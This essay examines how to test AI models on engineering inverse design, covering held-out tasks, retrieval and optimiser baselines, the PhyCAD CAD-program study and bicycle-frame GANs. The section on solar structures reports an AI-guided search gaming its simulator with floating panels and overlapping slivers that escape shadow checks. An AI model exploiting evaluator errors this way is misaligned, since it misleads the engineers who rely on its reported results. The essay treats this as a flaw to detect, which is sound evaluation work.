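### How far the result reaches

The orbit model had 109 million parameters and, before fine-tuning, was trained only on coordinates, with no text, no other physics and no examples of forces. The experiment therefore can't support the broad claim in the headline of The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* that AI models are not ready to make scientific discoveries.

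Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun but called the force only an "outcome". Most of the predictions across five simulated systems were poor. The formulas fitted to these predictions were simpler than those fitted to the orbit model's, possibly because the sample was much smaller.

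This test measured whether a model would recognise a force from a column of unlabelled numbers and then calculate hundreds of values. It is weak evidence of whether a model can use Newton's law when the problem names it, and the leading models of 2026 are very good at physics calculations of that kind. Those models learned from textbooks that state the laws, whereas a model trained only on netlists or simulated trajectories has to find them in the data, as the orbit model had to.

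## Held-out design tasks

Engineers usually start from a required behaviour and look for a design that achieves it. They call this inverse design. Predicting a voltage or a force, by contrast, starts from a known system and works out its behaviour. If f(x) is the behaviour of a design x, as simulated or measured, inverse design means finding an x for which f(x) meets the specification.

A design task may have many correct answers. Any unloaded divider in which R1 is 1.5 times R2 turns 10 V into 4 V, so a model that has learned only the statistics of the firm's archive can pass by returning the archived pair, 6 kΩ and 4 kΩ. The task becomes more informative if the divider must also draw 0.5 mA. Its resistances must then add up to 20 kΩ, so the only answer is 12 kΩ and 8 kΩ. Every archived divider draws 1 mA, so a model can't meet this specification by copying one or by keeping the usual total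 of 10 kΩ.

### Unseen specifications

The easiest way to hold out a task is to keep its specification out of training, but a design that meets it may still be in the training data. Removing a whole family of designs makes that less likely. If the training data are secret, a tester can at least use designs published after the training cutoff.

In *Separating learning from search and feedback in budgeted inverse design*, Yang and Wang (2026) set tasks that called for a unit cell, the small structure that repeats throughout a periodic material. Each target specified two stiffness values and a conductivity, and the design had to come within 2% of all three. To rule out stored answers, they kept a target only if each of the 358 designs in their catalogue missed at least one of these values by about 4.5% or more. They calculated each target from a hidden design, so they knew a solution existed.

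A tester can't mark designs by comparing them with one reference, because a different design may work just as well. In *Can It Actually Work?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) set AI agents 46 mechanism tasks, including clamps, transmissions and alarm clocks. One clock may need winding while another may need someone to raise a weight, so a separate agent adapts the test to each mechanism by identifying its controls and choosing where to apply loads. The requirements stay fixed, and a program then runs the simulation and decides whether the mechanism passes.

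### What to subtract from a success rate

Retrieval, the simplest baseline, returns the training design closest to the specification. Random search draws designs from the permitted range and keeps the best, which shows how easy the task is. A conventional optimiser repeatedly adjusts a design using simulation results, which shows what an engineer could achieve without the generator. All the methods should be allowed the same number of simulations, because a generator that simulates 30 candidates and returns the best has an advantage over a method that simulates only one.

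The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. Each method has up to 30 simulations for each of 200 held-out amplifier specifications.

| Method | Solved, all 200 tasks | Solved, the 160 that retrieval solves | Solved, the other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 164 (82%) | 156 | 8 |
| Retrieval | 160 (80%) | 160 | 0 |
| Random search | 60 (30%) | 52 | 8 |
| Optimiser | 190 (95%) | 158 | 32 |

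The generator solved 82% of the tasks, only two percentage points more than retrieval. It solved eight tasks that retrieval missed and missed four that retrieval solved. If either method were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those twelve tasks, a split at least that uneven would occur about 39% of the time. On the 40 tasks that required something new, the generator did no better than random search.

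Yang and Wang ran baselines of this kind, with 30 simulations per target. They tested each of the 36 targets three times, for 108 runs in total.

| Method | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|
| Closest stored design | 0 |
| Random search | 2 |
| Three conventional optimisers | 69 to 72 |
| Search guided by simple fits to the stored designs | 78 |
| Search guided by neural networks | 84 |

The simple fits were straight lines and planes through the stored data. In a larger, preplanned comparison on 200 new targets, the neural networks succeeded 84.4% of the time and the simple fits 83.5%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to 4.5 percentage points. A developer who compared the networks only with random search would have attributed their success to learning, even though the simple fits did about as well.

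Yang and Wang tested property-predicting networks rather than generative models. Generative models can beat conventional methods on some problems. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) compared three generative models with a traditional Bayesian method for designing gas-turbine combustors. Conditional flow matching, one of the three generative models, consistently did best. The problem was small, with six design parameters and three performance measures.

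### Realistic bicycle frames

*Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, showed what can happen when training rewards only resemblance to existing designs. Its dataset contained about 4,000 valid bicycle frames and 300 invalid ones. Each frame had 37 variables, such as tube dimensions, and the valid frames also had ten structural measurements, such as weight and deflection under load.

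The researchers trained three generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates designs and another learns to distinguish them from the training examples. The first, a plain GAN, had no other objective. Training also rewarded the second for the performance and variety of its designs, and the third for meeting performance targets and avoiding invalid frames.

The plain GAN's frames were the most similar to the collection but scored lowest on every measure of performance. According to MIT News' *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate*, none improved significantly on existing frames, and some were heavier and less structurally sound.

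Regenwetter and Ahmed (2022) reported more detailed figures for the same collection in an earlier paper, *Towards Goal, Feasibility, and Diversity-Oriented Deep Generative Models in Design*. They set each of the ten targets at a level that only the best quarter of existing frames reached.

| Source of the frames | Average share of targets met | Valid frames |
|---|---|---|
| Existing frames, picked at random | 24% | 100% |
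| Random blends of existing frames | 31.3% | 100% |
| Plain GAN | 28.6% | 65.2% |
| GAN rewarded for performance and variety | 48.4% | 87.1% |
| GAN also rewarded for targets and validity | 69.8% | 95.9% |

The plain GAN did slightly worse than randomly blending existing frames. The last GAN did much better, but its average score doesn't show whether it beat the best existing frames. Regenwetter and Ahmed also measured hypervolume, which grows when a set of designs includes better trade-offs between objectives. Existing frames scored 4.81 × 10⁻⁷ and the last GAN scored 3.82 × 10⁻⁷, so by this measure the best trade-offs were already in the collection.

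Resemblance is a poor guide to strength because a tiny change in a design can have a large effect. Regenwetter and colleagues show two nearly identical frames, one with a small gap in its structure, whose deflections under the same load differ more than a hundredfold. The GANs produced lists of numbers rather than sequences, but next-token prediction has the same weakness because it also rewards resemblance to the training data.

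### PhyCAD: limits on displacement, stress and mass

*PhyCAD* (Cui, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much larger test, using language models that write CAD programs. The researchers took existing programs and simulated each part in steel, with one end fixed and a force of 100 kN pulling on the other. They then gave the model a description of the part with the dimensions removed and only a rough range for its overall size. The model had to write a program for a part that met limits on displacement, stress and mass, each set 10% above the original part's value and rounded up.

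These limits allow little variation. In a plain bar pulled along its length, stress is F/A and mass is ρAL, where F is the force, A the cross-sectional area, L the length and ρ the density. A bar as long as the original must have at least 91% of the original's cross-sectional area to meet the stress limit and at most 110% to meet the mass limit, ignoring rounding.

Cui and colleagues trained five models, each with three or four billion parameters, to imitate 11,024 of the original programs. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on 62,670 further tasks, using a simulator to evaluate the results, and tested them on 3,373 others. The models wrote each test program in one go, without seeing any simulation results.

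| Model | Valid solid, after imitation | All requirements met, after imitation | Valid solid, after reinforcement | All requirements met, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-3B | 95.6% | 37.4% | 99.0% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 94.3% | 36.6% | 99.1% | 55.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 93.9% | 28.7% | 99.0% | 44.6% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 93.7% | 26.3% | 99.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.1% | 21.8% | 98.6% | 39.5% |

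The details of the reward mattered a great deal. For each training task, the model wrote four programs, and the software gave each a level L. Level 0 meant no valid solid, level 1 the wrong size or missing features, level 2 a failed simulation or a broken physical limit, and level 3 complete success. The main training signal was

A = L − average L of the four programs

so levels of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give signals of −1, 0, 0 and +1. A smaller term ranked programs on the same level, but it could never outweigh a difference in level. With a reward that lacked these levels, Qwen2.5-3B produced more valid solids than after imitation, but its success rate fell from 21.8% to 18.8%. Such a reward can let an improvement on one requirement make up for a failure on another.

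Large general-purpose models did worse when prompted directly. GPT-5.6 Sol met every requirement in 15.5% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 in 7.3%. They had not been trained on these tasks and had no simulator, so the comparison mainly shows the value of specialised training.

A gain of 15 to 21 percentage points on unseen tasks is good evidence that the models learned something about choosing dimensions from simulator feedback. But the published comparison has no retrieval or optimiser baseline. The test tasks came from the same collection as the training programs, so some training parts may already meet the test limits, perhaps after rescaling.

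The force was always 100 kN and the material always the same steel, just as the input in the divider archive was always 10 V. The models could therefore have learned which proportions suit that force without learning how force affects the design. A tester could double the force, keep the stress limit and raise the mass limit to allow a thicker part. A plain bar would then need twice the cross-sectional area, and a model that ignored the force would make it too thin.

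### What the model learned and what the search found

Allowing only one attempt shows most clearly what a model can do alone. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) gave eight models one attempt at each of 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 432 of those met the engineering requirements. The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were older than those Cui and colleagues prompted.

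Singh and colleagues also changed a named dimension in each program and rebuilt the part. In one program, changing the radius of a flange also changed the base of a cone and the circle of bolt holes. The part could be rebuilt at every setting, but at the smallest radius its stress was 3.43 MPa, compared with 1.15 MPa for the reference part. Simulating only the original dimensions could have missed the higher stress.

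Repeated attempts raise the success rate even if nothing is learned between them. With a probability p of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each fresh guess has a 10% chance of success (p = 10%), ten independent guesses (k = 10) have a 65% chance of including at least one success. A system that revises its designs has to beat this figure to show that its revisions are better than fresh guesses.

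*Physics-in-the-Loop* (Berger, Usama et al., 2026) compares generative, agentic and hybrid CAD systems. In the hybrid system, language-model agents plan a part, write its program and revise it after a finite-element analysis. Each task specifies the supports, the forces and the space available. The part's safety factor (its material's strength divided by the highest stress) must be between 2 and 5. With simulation feedback, 49 of 83 designs (59%) met this requirement. When the agents could judge designs only by appearance, 6 of 27 (22%) did, and most of the others were stronger than necessary.

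Their comparison with earlier generative and agentic systems is much weaker. It relies on how often programs ran and how many faces the parts had (an average of 83.1 against 24.2). A part with more faces isn't necessarily better, and Berger and colleagues blame some failures on overly complex shapes.

They also compared the hybrid system with topology optimisation, which took 18.6 seconds per task. They list 28.7 seconds for their own system, but elsewhere give that figure as the time for a single revision. The models needed 2.5 to 6 revisions on average, so a typical design probably took one to three minutes. The system's advantage over the optimiser is that it produces an editable CAD program.

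The mechanism tasks show how much the same model can gain from better tests. The table gives the number solved out of 46.

| Support during design | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Structured tests, pass or fail results only | 0 | 8 |
| Structured tests, detailed results | 22 | 19 |

The first row doesn't show pure single attempts, because the agents could write their own tests. Astra's result of zero is also hard to interpret, because Astra stopped early in some runs.

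Detailed results help an agent find the cause of a failure. Another model, Fable 5.1, designed a gripper that worked once but left the object tipped over, so the second grasp had a force of 0 N instead of the required 10 N. After seeing this result, Fable widened the contact pads and the support, and the second grasp reached 14.4 N. The simulator's force reading revealed the fault, but choosing a suitable repair took some knowledge of mechanics, so the system's success can't be credited to the simulator or the model alone.

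A tester can separate the two by replacing one part and keeping the other. When Yang and Wang stopped using simulation results to correct the next proposal, success fell from 84.4% to 66.5% with the neural networks and from 83.5% to 63% with the simple fits. In that setting, feedback added about 20 percentage points, and using neural networks instead of simple fits added about one when feedback was kept. *Conditional Flow Matching for ML-Based Inverse Design Problems* (2026) similarly keeps the search fixed by passing each generator's designs to the same optimiser with the same budget.

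### Learning the simulator's mistakes

Reinforcement learning with a simulator lets a model change a design and see how the score changes, which it can't do with an archive. For example, it can try a thinner wall, receive a worse score, and so learn how thickness affects stress. But the simulator's errors also affect the score, and training rewards designs that benefit from them.

A search for better solar structures found two such errors. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that arranges solar panels, while a simulator calculated the energy they would collect in a day. The first high-scoring designs had panels floating in mid-air. After the researchers added a check that every panel was connected to the ground, the search produced slivers less than a millimetre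 wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator missed the shadows between them, so it counted sunlight that other panels should have blocked.

After they fixed that too, the best design collected 2.9% more energy than a human-designed open cube with the same panel area. This search didn't retrain the language model, but reinforcement learning could build the same tricks into a model's weights.

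The PhyCAD results don't show that this happened, but they can't rule it out, because the same simulator evaluated designs in both training and testing. One possible gap is the stress check, which ignores the most highly stressed 1% of the part's volume. This is a reasonable way to avoid false peaks at sharp corners, but a part could still pass with twice the permitted stress in a narrow neck that makes up half a percent of its volume.

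Learned simulators carry a greater risk, because they can be badly wrong on designs unlike their training data. *Generative Inverse Design* (2025) reports that 77.2% of a generator's valid designs were quieter than a conventional optimiser's. But a neural network predicted those noise levels, and it gave 108.81 decibels for the optimiser's design when the true value was 103.38. It predicted 74.83 decibels for the best generated design, far below anything in the dataset. These figures are therefore weak evidence that the generated designs are quieter. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend that developers who train on a performance measure check the results with different ones.

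Checking the designs with a second solver, or with the same one at a finer resolution, can expose such errors. Yang and Wang divided each unit cell into a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 small cubes. On one set of 108 runs, the neural-network search met the target 94 times and the simple fits 87 times. When they recalculated both the targets and the designs on a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, the counts fell to 57 for the neural networks and 60 for the simple fits, so many of the original matches had depended on the coarse grid.

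Two solvers may still share an assumption, such as perfectly rigid joints or flawless material. A prototype tests those assumptions and the effects of manufacturing errors.

### Selected examples and small task sets

Zhang and colleagues 3D-printed several of their mechanisms, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-driven timer. The prototypes show that some of the designs can be built and operated, but the researchers chose which ones to print, so the prototypes don't show how often a design that succeeds in simulation would work in practice. The AnalogToBi amplifier simulations have the same limitation. Building and testing a random sample of the designs that passed in simulation, chosen before any were built, would give an estimate of that rate.

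Small task sets also leave wide margins of error. With 22 successes in 46 tasks, the 95% interval for Astra's success rate runs from about 34% to 62%. Forty-six tasks are easily enough to distinguish this result from the single success with requirements alone, but not from Grok's 19 successes. In the load-case study, the percentages for designs made without simulation feedback imply only four to ten designs per model, too few to rank the models.

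Yang and Wang's results show that a small set of targets can be misleading. On their first 72 targets, the neural networks led the simple fits by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 11.6. On the 200 new targets, the lead shrank to 0.9 points, and the interval included zero.
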